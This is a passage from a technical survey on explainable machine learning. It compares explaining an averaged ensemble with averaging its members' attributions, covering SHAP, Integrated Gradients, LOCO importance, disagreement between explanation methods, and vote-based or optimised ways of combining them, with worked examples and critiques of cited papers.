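The combined method was best on every dataset, but agreement remained poor on German Credit and the credit-card data, which have 70 and 90 input features. With DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, adding the paths lowered agreement on German Credit from 27% for the plain ensemble to 22%.

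The paper's claimed gain of up to fivefold is a reduction in the number of trained networks, not an increase in agreement. With raw gradients on the census data, plain ensembles needed 20 networks to reach 60% agreement, and the combined method needed 4. On the home-equity data, the combined method reached about 40% with 2 networks instead of 12. Only training takes less computation, because four networks with 50 perturbed copies each still require 200 gradient computations per explanation. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, since the team appears to have chosen the noise levels using the same test cases it used to report the results.

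Perturbation samples only models near the networks that the team has already trained, and a path samples only models along one route between two of them. Both methods also keep the dataset, the architecture and the training settings fixed, although Ley and colleagues note that many other settings gave nearly the same test accuracy. Two ensembles built this way can therefore agree closely on an explanation that would have changed with a different learning rate or another sample of borrowers.

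## Explaining an averaged model or averaging its members' explanations

An analyst who has retrained a model ten times can either average the ten models' predictions and explain the averaged model (model-level ensembling) or explain each model and average the ten attributions (explanation averaging). For gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the two procedures give identical scores if every model uses the same baseline or background data. For absolute scores, rankings and importance measures based on prediction error, they can give very different results.

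### When the two procedures agree

Let $\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m(x)$ be the averaged model. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla \bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla f_m(x).$$

For Integrated Gradients with a shared baseline, the path and the multiplier $x_i - x'_i$ are the same for all members, so the averaged model's attribution is again the average of the members' attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* lists this property, linearity, among its axioms, requiring the attribution of $af_1 + bf_2$ to be $a$ times that of $f_1$ plus $b$ times that of $f_2$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a weighted average of models as the standard case.

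SHAP is also linear, because its scores are weighted sums of coalition values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) writes each coalition value as an expectation of the model's output over a chosen background distribution $D$. If all members use the same $D$, averaging the models therefore averages every coalition value. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses this linearity for bagged and boosted ensembles, whose outputs are weighted sums of their members' outputs.

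The average of the members' SHAP scores can differ from the averaged model's score if the members don't share a background. Suppose $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = -x$, and each model uses its own training sample as background, with means 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, SHAP gives the first model a score of $2 - 0 = 2$ and the second a score of $-(2 - 1) = -1$, so the average score is 0.5. But the averaged model returns 0 for every input, so its SHAP score is 0 with any background.

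*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows causal links between features instead of a straight line, similarly requires the ensemble's members to share one causal graph and one set of mechanisms. The paper treats this as automatic for an ensemble trained on one dataset, but it holds automatically only if the analyst fixes the graph and mechanisms once instead of estimating them separately for each member.

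Methods that sample at random satisfy the identity exactly only if all models get the same draws, such as the same noise in SmoothGrad or the same coalitions in Kernel SHAP. With separate draws, explainer noise also makes the two results differ. LIME is linear if it uses the same perturbed copies for all models and fits them by ordinary weighted least squares, because the fitted coefficients are then linear functions of the model's outputs. The identity fails if LIME first selects a few features for each model.

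The identity also saves memory, because one can explain the sampled networks one at a time and average the maps. Explaining the averaged prediction directly would mean storing the weights and computations of every network at once. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove the identity for gradients, Integrated Gradients and a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which in ReLU networks multiplies the gradient by the input. It holds everywhere except at the kinks, where the gradient does not exist.

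### What the average describes

For these methods, the average attribution is therefore exactly faithful to the averaged model, but it may not describe any individual member. The linear models in the previous section gave income weights of 1.0 and 0.4. Their average, 0.7, is the ensemble's income weight, but it is wrong for both members.

An attribution that exactly matches the ensemble's still has the limits of the attribution method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have completeness and a different property that they also call linearity. This property requires that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For such methods, they prove that a moderately rich class of models contains pairs with the same attribution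 and arbitrarily different behaviour near the input. A positive SHAP score for income therefore does not establish that a higher income would raise the ensemble's output.

### Where the equality fails

The equality can fail when a nonlinear step separates the averaged output from the reported score. For classifiers, that step is often softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs (logits) into probabilities. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the logits.

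Suppose two models have logits $z_1 = 6a$ and $z_2 = b$, and an input has $a = b = 1$. Their probabilities are 0.998 and 0.731. An ensemble that averages probabilities predicts 0.864, and one that averages logits predicts $1/(1+e^{-3.5})$, or 0.971. The table compares the gradients.

| Quantity | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' probability gradients | 0.007 | 0.098 |
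| Gradient of the averaged probability | 0.007 | 0.098 |
| Gradient of the probability from averaged logits | 0.085 | 0.014 |

The first two rows agree, as they must. But if the ensemble averages logits, $a$ matters six times as much as $b$, while averaging the members' probability gradients ranks $b$ above $a$. The first model is so confident that its probability hardly responds to $a$, but averaging the logits moves the ensemble to a region where its probability still does. Explaining the logits instead can avoid the error, since their average gradients are 3 and 0.5 under both procedures. Boosted classifiers have the same problem because they usually sum their trees' outputs on the logit scale.

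Ensembles commonly average either their members' probabilities or their logits. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that both methods give the correct answer a log-probability at least as high as the members do on average. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) reports a slight advantage for averaging probabilities, although the average there was over altered copies of an image rather than over models.

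The choice of which outputs to average also affects confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020), the averaged probabilities of 30 networks were less confident than those of the individual networks. An explanation of "the ensemble" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which outputs the ensemble averages.

Majority voting is a more extreme case because a vote count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The averaged gradients that Black and colleagues compute for their selective ensembles explain the members' average score, not the vote that decides the label.

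### Absolute values, ranks and normalised maps

Consider the models $f_1(x) = 2x$ and $f_2(x) = -2x$. Their average is 0 for every $x$, so its absolute gradient is 0. The members' gradients are 2 and −2, which also average to 0, as linearity requires. But the average of their absolute gradients is 2. In general,

$$\Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m g_m\Big| \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |g_m|,$$

and the two sides are equal only if no two gradients have opposite signs. A team that averages finished heat maps of absolute gradients from several networks is computing the right-hand side.

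Both 0 and 2 are correct, but for different questions. If the averaged model makes the decision, changing $x$ has no effect on the outcome, so $x$ should get a score of 0. A researcher who wants to know whether the individual models use $x$ needs the score of 2, because a score of 0 would wrongly suggest that they don't use it.

Neither number shows that the models disagree about the direction of the effect. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) proposes summarizing pools of sparse regression models more fully, with the average coefficient, the average absolute coefficient, how often each sign occurs, and the range. For the two models above, these would be 0, 2, half positive and half negative, and −2 to 2.

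Averaging ranks instead of scores can also change which feature comes first. Suppose one model scores features A and B at 0.9 and 0.1, and two other models each score them at 0.2 and 0.3. The average scores are 0.43 and 0.23, which puts A first. But two of the three models rank B first, so B has the better average rank. Ranking discards the size of the gap between the first model's scores, which is useful if that model is an outlier but misleading if the goal is to explain the averaged model.

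Rescaling each map before averaging has a similar effect. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) rescales each heat map to sum to one because it averages maps from different explanation methods, whose scores have no common scale. When one method explains several models, the scale carries information that rescaling removes. If two models give two pixels scores of (8, 2) and (0.1, 0.9), the averaged model gives them 4.05 and 1.45, so the first pixel gets 74% of the total. Rescaling first gives both models equal influence, and the first pixel's share falls to 45%.

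### Importance based on prediction error

Scientists often want one score per feature for a whole population, such as how much a protein helps to predict a disease. Random forests compute such a score in every tree and average the results (*Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2020), so this kind of averaging is already routine. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (ICML 2026) that averaging explanations is often the wrong choice for importance measures based on prediction error.

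Their main case is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO). The analyst trains one model $f$ on all features and another, $f^{-j}$, on all features except $j$. The importance of feature $j$ is the increase in the average loss $\mathcal R$ on new data:

$$\psi_j = \mathcal{R}(f^{-j}) - \mathcal{R}(f).$$

The true importance uses the best possible predictor in each case. A trained model has a higher loss than the best possible predictor, and the difference is its excess risk. Write $\mathcal E$ for the excess risk of the full model and $\mathcal E^{-j}$ for that of the reduced model. Paillard and colleagues show that

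$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The last term is the error from measuring losses on a finite test set, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The result requires that the trained model's loss converge to the best possible loss and that this loss have finite variance. Earlier theory by Williamson and colleagues assumed that the excess risk shrinks faster than the test-set error and can be ignored. Paillard and colleagues argue that flexible models with many features learn too slowly for this assumption to hold.

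When an importance score is based on squared error, variance in the predictions biases the score. Suppose each of ten models predicts the truth plus an independent error with variance 0.3. Each model then has an excess risk of 0.3, so their average excess risk is also 0.3. Averaging their predictions instead gives a model with an excess risk of 0.03. Averaging the scores reduces their variance, but it can't remove an excess risk that every member has.

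Paillard and colleagues summarize the advantage in one formula. For squared error and $M$ models whose predictions have pairwise correlation $r$, it is

$$\text{error}_{\text{ensemble}} = \Big(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\Big)\,\text{error}_{\text{averaged scores}} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The factor is the one that governed the variance of an average in the previous section. With $r = 0.5$ and 10 models, it is 0.55, so model-level ensembling leaves a little over half the error. (The last line of the appendix proof misprints the factor as $1 + (1-r)/M$.)

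The formula depends on a strong assumption about bias. Write $b^2$ and $V$ for the squared bias and the variance of the full models' predictions, $b_{-j}^2$ and $V_{-j}$ for those of the reduced models, and $\kappa$ for the factor. Apart from the test-set term, the two errors are

$$\text{averaged scores: } (b_{-j}^2 - b^2) + (V_{-j} - V), \qquad \text{ensemble: } (b_{-j}^2 - b^2) + \kappa\,(V_{-j} - V).$$

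The second is $\kappa$ times the first only if the full and reduced models have the same squared bias. The proof is right that an ensemble has the same bias as its members, but it then drops the bias terms, which requires this extra assumption. It also uses the same $r$ for both models.

Without the assumption, model-level ensembling can do worse than averaging the scores. If the full models have a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 0.3, and the reduced models have 0.2 and 0.1, both excess risks are 0.3. They happen to cancel, so averaging the scores gives the right importance. Ensembling with $\kappa = 0.55$ lowers the excess risks to 0.165 and 0.255, which leaves an error of 0.09. Convexity of the loss guarantees that ensembling reduces each excess risk, but not the difference between them.

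For squared error, an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus the average squared distance of their predictions from the ensemble's prediction. If this spread is $D$ for the full models and $D^{-j}$ for the models fitted without feature $j$, the ensemble's LOCO score equals the average of its members' LOCO scores plus $D - D^{-j}$. The two procedures therefore give the same score when leaving out the feature does not change the spread.

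The team extends its error decomposition to SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's reduction in loss among the features. The error for SAGE is a weighted sum of differences in excess risk over all subsets of features.

### Why resampling a feature gains little

Permutation importance and conditional importance use only one model. They replace feature $j$ with a random draw and measure how much the loss rises. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values across rows, while conditional importance draws a value that is plausible given the other features.

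Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $e = f - f^*$ the model's error, and $\tilde X$ the input after the replacement. With squared loss and independent noise in the outcome, the measured importance is, apart from the test-set error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f^*(\tilde X))^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f^*(\tilde X))\,e(\tilde X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e(\tilde X)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[e(X)^2\big].$$

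The first term is the true importance. If the replacement comes from the correct conditional distribution, $\tilde X$ has the same distribution as $X$ and the last two terms cancel. The remaining error is linear in $e$, so it is the same whether we average the models or their scores. Conditional importance therefore gains almost nothing from averaging the models instead of their scores.

Paillard and colleagues reach the same conclusion for permutation importance, under the additional assumption that the data have positive density everywhere. That assumption does not make the squared errors cancel. Shuffling one of two strongly correlated features produces unusual combinations of values, on which models may make much larger errors, so model-level ensembling might help more than Paillard and colleagues predict. Their experiments don't test this, because the features were either independent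 or had a correlation of only 0.3.

### Benchmarks and the UK Biobank

The experiments used three functions that are standard in research on variable importance, each with 20 input features of which only a few matter. In the Friedman benchmark, for example, the outcome is

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_0X_1) + 20(X_2 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_3 + 5X_4 + \text{noise}.$$

The G-function multiplies the effects of its features, and the Ishigami function combines sines with a fourth power. The noise was as strong as the signal. Paillard and colleagues trained neural networks and decision trees and treated the importances estimated from 100,000 samples as the truth. They repeated each comparison with 100 random seeds.

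For LOCO and SAGE, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate importances and separated relevant from irrelevant features better than averaging its members' scores. The advantage was larger when the members had different training samples than when they differed only in their seeds. With the neural network on the Friedman data, averaging the scores sometimes gave lower variance, but its larger bias made its total error higher. For conditional importance, the difference was negligible. For permutation importance, the ensemble's scores were barely more accurate, although it predicted much better than its members.

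The formula should work best when the bias is small, as it is on these benchmarks, because both kinds of model can fit all three functions almost perfectly given enough data. The advantage also held with 100 features and a larger network, and with TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data.

In the UK Biobank study, the team predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants. From 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models on resampled data. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models.

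Both procedures ranked known markers of body fat, such as leptin and FABP4, among the most important proteins. Only the ensemble gave clearly positive importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, which have known links to insulin and fat mass. With averaged scores, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero.

This is suggestive, but the true ranking is unknown, and biological plausibility is a flexible standard. The ten models also had deliberately varied settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some probably performed poorly. Averaging the scores of well-tuned models might have worked better.

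### Averages over many good models

Other methods, such as the Rashomon Importance Distribution, collect feature importances from a large set of good models. Paillard and colleagues criticise this work for not comparing its results with feature importances computed from an ensemble. The comparison would be informative, but the goals differ. An ensemble's LOCO score estimates how much a feature helps the best possible predictor, while a collection of scores describes how much acceptable models rely on the feature and how that reliance varies between them.

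*CASHomon Sets* (2026) plots each feature's importance in every model instead of one average. On one task, a competing set of decision trees included models that predicted worse than a constant, which gave some features negative importance. Any average over such a set depends heavily on the tolerance that decides which models count as good.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures a feature's importance by how much worse a pool of near-optimal trees performs when the trees can't use it. On its "bank" dataset, the feature ranking from the single best tree had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, while the ranking from 100 trees reached 0.64. This shows that the rankings converge, but not that they are accurate, because the 10,000-tree ranking is only a reference point.

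### Which procedure serves which target

If an ensemble makes the decisions, the ensemble is the model to explain, on the scale used to average its members' outputs. For linear methods, averaging the members' attributions gives the same result with less computation. For absolute values, ranks and LOCO, one has to average the models first. Ley and colleagues note that SmoothGrad smooths only the explanation, while averaging their perturbed models also smooths the decisions. The gains in agreement they report therefore apply to a lender that actually uses the ensemble.

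If the target is the training procedure, averaging the members' LOCO scores estimates it directly, while the ensemble's score describes a model that a team deploying one model at a time will never use. Paillard and colleagues treat excess risk as error, but it is part of what this team wants to measure.

If the goal is to explain the relationship in the data, the evidence favours explaining the averaged model for LOCO and SAGE, at least with flexible models. This takes no more training than averaging the members' explanations, because both approaches need the same models. For LOCO with 20 features and ten members, those are ten full models and 200 reduced ones.

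When a bank deploys only one member, neither average explains its decisions, for the reason given in the first section. Including the deployed model in the average hardly helps, because with ten members whose scores are independent, the expected squared distance between the average score and the deployed model's score is still 90% of the variance between models. In the example above, if the bank deploys $f_1 = 2x$, raising $x$ by one unit raises the output by 2, but the averaged explanation gives $x$ a score of 0.

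The applicant should get the explanation of the deployed model. If the average is reported at all, it should be reported separately, as information about what retraining might change. LOCO doesn't suit this case either, because it compares the deployed model with a second model trained without the feature. Permutation importance needs only the deployed model.

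## Combining explanation methods and architectures by vote or weight

The previous section combined models under one attribution method. One can also combine methods on one model, since different methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on one prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs.

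### How far methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. They used enough samples for the scores to settle. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, Kernel SHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions. Noise in the explainers therefore accounts for little of the remaining disagreement.

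For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several test cases. On news articles, where the features are words, two methods usually placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole image regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

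In a separate study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. They often chose a method for its reputation or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% rely on arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

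### Sensitivity and contribution

Averaging methods makes sense if they all estimate the same quantity with some error. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes two quantities that attribution methods measure. Gradients measure sensitivity, the response of the output to a small change in a feature. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients measure how much the feature contributed to the output, which the paper calls saliency.

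For the linear model $f = 3a + 2b + c$ at the input $a = 0.5$, $b = 2$, $c = 6$, the gradient scores the features 3, 2 and 1, so $a$ ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5, 4 and 6, so $c$ ranks first. SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from its average. If the averages are 0, 1 and 6, the scores are 1.5, 2 and 0, so $b$ ranks first. All three calculations are exact. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, so averaging them would not remove any error.

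The example also explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. The raw gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad on tabular data, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. In a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the gradient, and gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that four gradient-based methods are equivalent or approximate each other under certain conditions. Sarpong and Commey add that DeepLIFT, with one of its rules, approaches Integrated Gradients as the change in the input becomes small.

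*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and SmoothGrad, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and loss function they use. No method can be the best approximation in every neighbourhood. Averaging several methods therefore mixes their neighbourhoods, and the mixture may not match the neighbourhood that matters for the decision.

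Some disagreement really is error, such as the difference between two sampled estimates of the same SHAP values, and averaging can reduce it.

### Averages and votes

The simplest way to combine methods is to put their scores on a common scale, for example by making each map sum to one, and average them. A variant by Rieger and Hansen also divides each feature's average by the standard deviation of its scores across methods, to demote features on which the methods disagree. This can rank a feature that scores low under both methods above one that scores much higher under both, unless the small constant that the formula adds to the denominator is large enough to prevent it. Without the constant, a feature with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.6/0.2 = 3, while one with scores of 0.10 and 0.11 gets 0.105/0.005 = 21.

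Voting rules avoid the problem of scale by using only the rankings. In a Borda count with $d$ features, each method gives $d-1$ points to its top feature, $d-2$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The table applies it to the linear model above.

| Method | Ranking | Points for $a$ | Points for $b$ | Points for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $a, b, c$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | $a, b, c$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
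| Integrated Gradients | $c, b, a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total of these three | $a, b, c$ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | $c, b, a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT | $c, b, a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total of all five | $c, b, a$ | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Adding two methods that only repeat the scores of Integrated Gradients reverses the result of the vote. The vote therefore depends on how many versions of each idea the analyst happens to include. Averaging the normalised scores instead of voting gives the same reversal.

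The voting rule can also change the order of the features. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) give a feature a score of one over the square of its rank, so a first place counts as much as four second places. With the first three methods in the table, this rule puts $c$ ahead of $b$ (1.22 against 0.75), whereas the Borda count puts $b$ ahead of $c$.

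Chatterjee and colleagues combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that finds rules under which the prediction stays the same. They weight each explanation's vote by its scores for complexity, faithfulness and stability. They mainly want the combined explanation to avoid the worst score on any of these measures. That is a modest standard, since an explanation could meet it and still be worse than the best single method on all three.

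Weighting the votes can reduce the influence of a bad model. *WISCA* (2025) compares ways of combining explanations on tabular datasets where the relevant features are known. Plain voting performed poorly on three datasets, and in all three cases the group included a nearest-neighbour model that had trained badly.

### Weights chosen by optimisation

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each prediction. Given attributions $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ from $k$ methods, they form

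$$\phi^\omega = \sum_{i=1}^k \omega_i\,\phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1,$$

and look for the weights that minimise a measure of error. Their measure of faithfulness is infidelity,

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input, such as replacing some pixels with blurred ones. The term $I^\top\phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Their measure of robustness is average sensitivity, the expected squared distance between the attributions of $x$ and of a slightly noisy copy. The team minimises infidelity, average sensitivity, or their sum.

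Each of these objectives is a quadratic function of the weights, so standard software can find the global minimum. Decker and colleagues also prove an identity, which for infidelity reads

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_i \omega_i\big(I^\top(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is never negative, so a combination is at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores. The same relation made an ensemble's squared error lower than its members' average error. An arbitrary combination is not guaranteed to beat the best member, but an optimally weighted one can't do worse, because the weights could all go to that member.

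The identity requires every method to have the same target. This is true for infidelity, where the target is the model's actual drop in output, but average sensitivity compares each method with its own map of the noisy input. If two methods each return a fixed map regardless of the input, and the two maps differ, both methods have zero sensitivity, but the identity would give their average a negative sensitivity, which is impossible. The weaker claim still holds because squared distance is convex, so the average's sensitivity cannot exceed the weighted average of the members' sensitivities.

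In practice, the software has to estimate the optimal weights from a finite number $m$ of random perturbations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is worse than the optimum by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With seven methods, 50 perturbations and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.79. The constant $C$ depends on the largest errors the methods can make, so the bound may be too loose to guarantee much for a single image.

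In the experiments, the team chose the weights using 50 perturbations and evaluated them using 200 new ones on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for ResNet-18. Lower is better in both columns, and each column reports a combination of a different set of seven methods.

| Explanation | Average sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) |
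| Equal-weight average | 0.529 | 2.928 |
| Weights optimised for the sum of both | 0.427 | 2.729 |
| Weights optimised for the measure in the column | 0.410 | 2.595 |

The equal-weight average was worse than the best single method on both sensitivity and infidelity. Optimising the weights for one measure improved on the best single method for that measure by 15% for sensitivity and 11% for infidelity. Optimising them for the sum of both measures gave improvements of 12% and 6%. The improvement in infidelity persisted when pixels were replaced with zeros or the image mean instead of blurred values.

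"Provably better" means better on the chosen measure, and sensitivity is a risky measure to optimise alone. Guided backpropagation had the lowest sensitivity of any single method on ResNet-18, so optimising only for sensitivity would tend to favour it, even though its maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. Infidelity is a safer measure here because it compares the attribution with the model's outputs.

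For most methods, the weights varied between images across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the preferred methods differed between networks. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well. Some of the variation may come from estimating the weights with 50 perturbations, or from near-duplicate methods, which can swap weight without making the combined explanation much worse.

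Explanations are harder to compare when the weights vary between images. A pixel's score may be mostly a gradient in one image and mostly a Grad-CAM value in the next, so the reader needs the weights to know what the score means. The variation is easier to interpret when all the candidates are the same method with different settings. When the team combined six versions of LIME, the sparser versions received more weight for images with small objects, as one would hope.

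### Ten methods and five voting rules

Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested voting at a larger scale in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a paper for the ESANN neural-network conference in April 2026. They applied ten methods to image classifiers: raw gradients, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation and two gradient-based approximations of SHAP. They averaged the scores within patches of 14 by 14 pixels and kept the 20 highest-ranked patches.

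To combine the rankings, they used simple averaging and four voting rules. Besides the Borda count, these were:

- **Reciprocal rank fusion** gives each patch one over its rank plus a constant, and adds up the results.
- **The Kemeny–Young rule** picks the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs of patches relative to the votes.
- **The Schulze method** compares every pair of patches by majority vote and ranks them by chains of victories.

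To test an explanation, the team replaced its top patches with the average colour of the dataset and measured the network's accuracy. Lower accuracy means the explanation found patches the network needed. They also measured the share of predictions that stayed the same after masking; again, lower is better. The paper defines this measure as the share of predictions that change, but its numbers and direction of improvement only fit the share that stays the same. The results below are for ResNet-18. DermaMNIST is a dataset of skin images.

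| Combination | ImageNet, accuracy after masking | ImageNet, predictions unchanged | DermaMNIST, accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Borda, all ten | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
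| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet, every combination of all ten methods did worse than the best single method. Filtering lowered the accuracy after masking below the best method's 0.34 under all four voting rules, but the best single method still beat every filtered vote on the share of unchanged predictions. The paper's conclusion that filtered voting gives reliable improvements is therefore too strong for ImageNet, though it fits the skin images better. The masked images also differ from the training images, which may explain part of every drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues retrained their networks because of this mismatch.

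### The noise model and the filter

The filter rests on a theory of how rankings vary. Suppose there is one true ranking $\pi^*$ and each method returns a noisy version $\pi$ of it, with probability

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}.$$

Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, such as the sum of the differences in each feature's rank, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the methods are also independent, a suitable voting rule can recover the true ranking better than any single method. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this model directly, because the true ranking is unknown and may not exist.

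Instead, they put the consensus in the place of the truth:

1. Select the top $n$ explanations and combine them with a voting rule.
2. For each image, measure the distance from each selected ranking to the combined one.
3. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to check whether the distances follow the exponential form.
4. Use the smallest $n$ that passes.

The assumption fails badly in the linear model above. Suppose the true ranking is $a, b, c$ and $\gamma = 1$. The formula gives the reversed ranking $c, b, a$ a probability of about 1.4%, yet Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT return it every time. The methods' rankings form two clusters instead of scattering around one true ranking. A subset taken from either cluster would agree perfectly with its own consensus, so a filter that selects for agreement could keep either cluster and discard the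 other.

A filter based on closeness to the consensus can also remove a method that disagrees for good reason. Suppose a classifier relies so heavily on a watermark that its output has levelled off, and small changes to the watermark no longer affect it. The gradient there is zero, but occlusion, which covers the watermark, finds a large drop in the output. If most of the methods are gradient-like, occlusion is the outlier, and the filter would remove the method that found the problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, both in the study's set of methods, can also give a score of zero to a feature that changed the prediction.

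The improved masking scores suggest that, on average, the filter removed more error than useful disagreement among the methods, at least for finding patches whose removal matters. The scores don't show that the noise model was responsible. Xu and colleagues do not state how they rank the methods before taking the top $n$. If they rank them by quality, dropping the weakest methods could produce the gain by itself. Combining the best three or four methods without the statistical test would have been a useful control.

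The team also tested the independence assumption by training separate models on disjoint parts of a dataset, and found no meaningful difference from models trained on the same data. Disjoint data makes the models independent, but the methods are still closely related. Five of the ten methods measure contributions relative to a baseline, and occlusion and feature ablation both delete parts of the input, so the methods' votes are less independent than their number suggests.

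### A committee of architectures

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) kept the explanation method fixed and combined networks of many different designs, whereas the retraining studies above varied the random seed of a single design. They used 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 fine-tuned to recognise bird species in the CUB-200-2011 dataset. For each image, they explained every network's prediction with LIME or SmoothGrad, normalised the maps and averaged them. They squared the LIME scores first, so image regions that counted against the predicted class raised the consensus as much as those that counted for it.

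The bird dataset has hand-drawn outlines of the birds. The consensus matched these outlines better than any individual network's map did, and a consensus of 15 networks matched them almost as well as one of all 85. Networks whose maps were closer to the consensus also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.8 on ImageNet and 0.9 on the birds.

This match is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the outline records where the bird is, and the network may have used something else. Suppose each network's map shows the bird plus a patch of background that differs from network to network. Averaging the maps removes the patches and leaves the bird, whether the patches are noise or each network really relies on its own piece of background. The consensus matches the outline equally well in both cases, but in the second it hides each network's reliance on the background. Comparing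 the outline with a control map that highlights the centre of every photograph would show how much of the match comes from photographers centring the bird.

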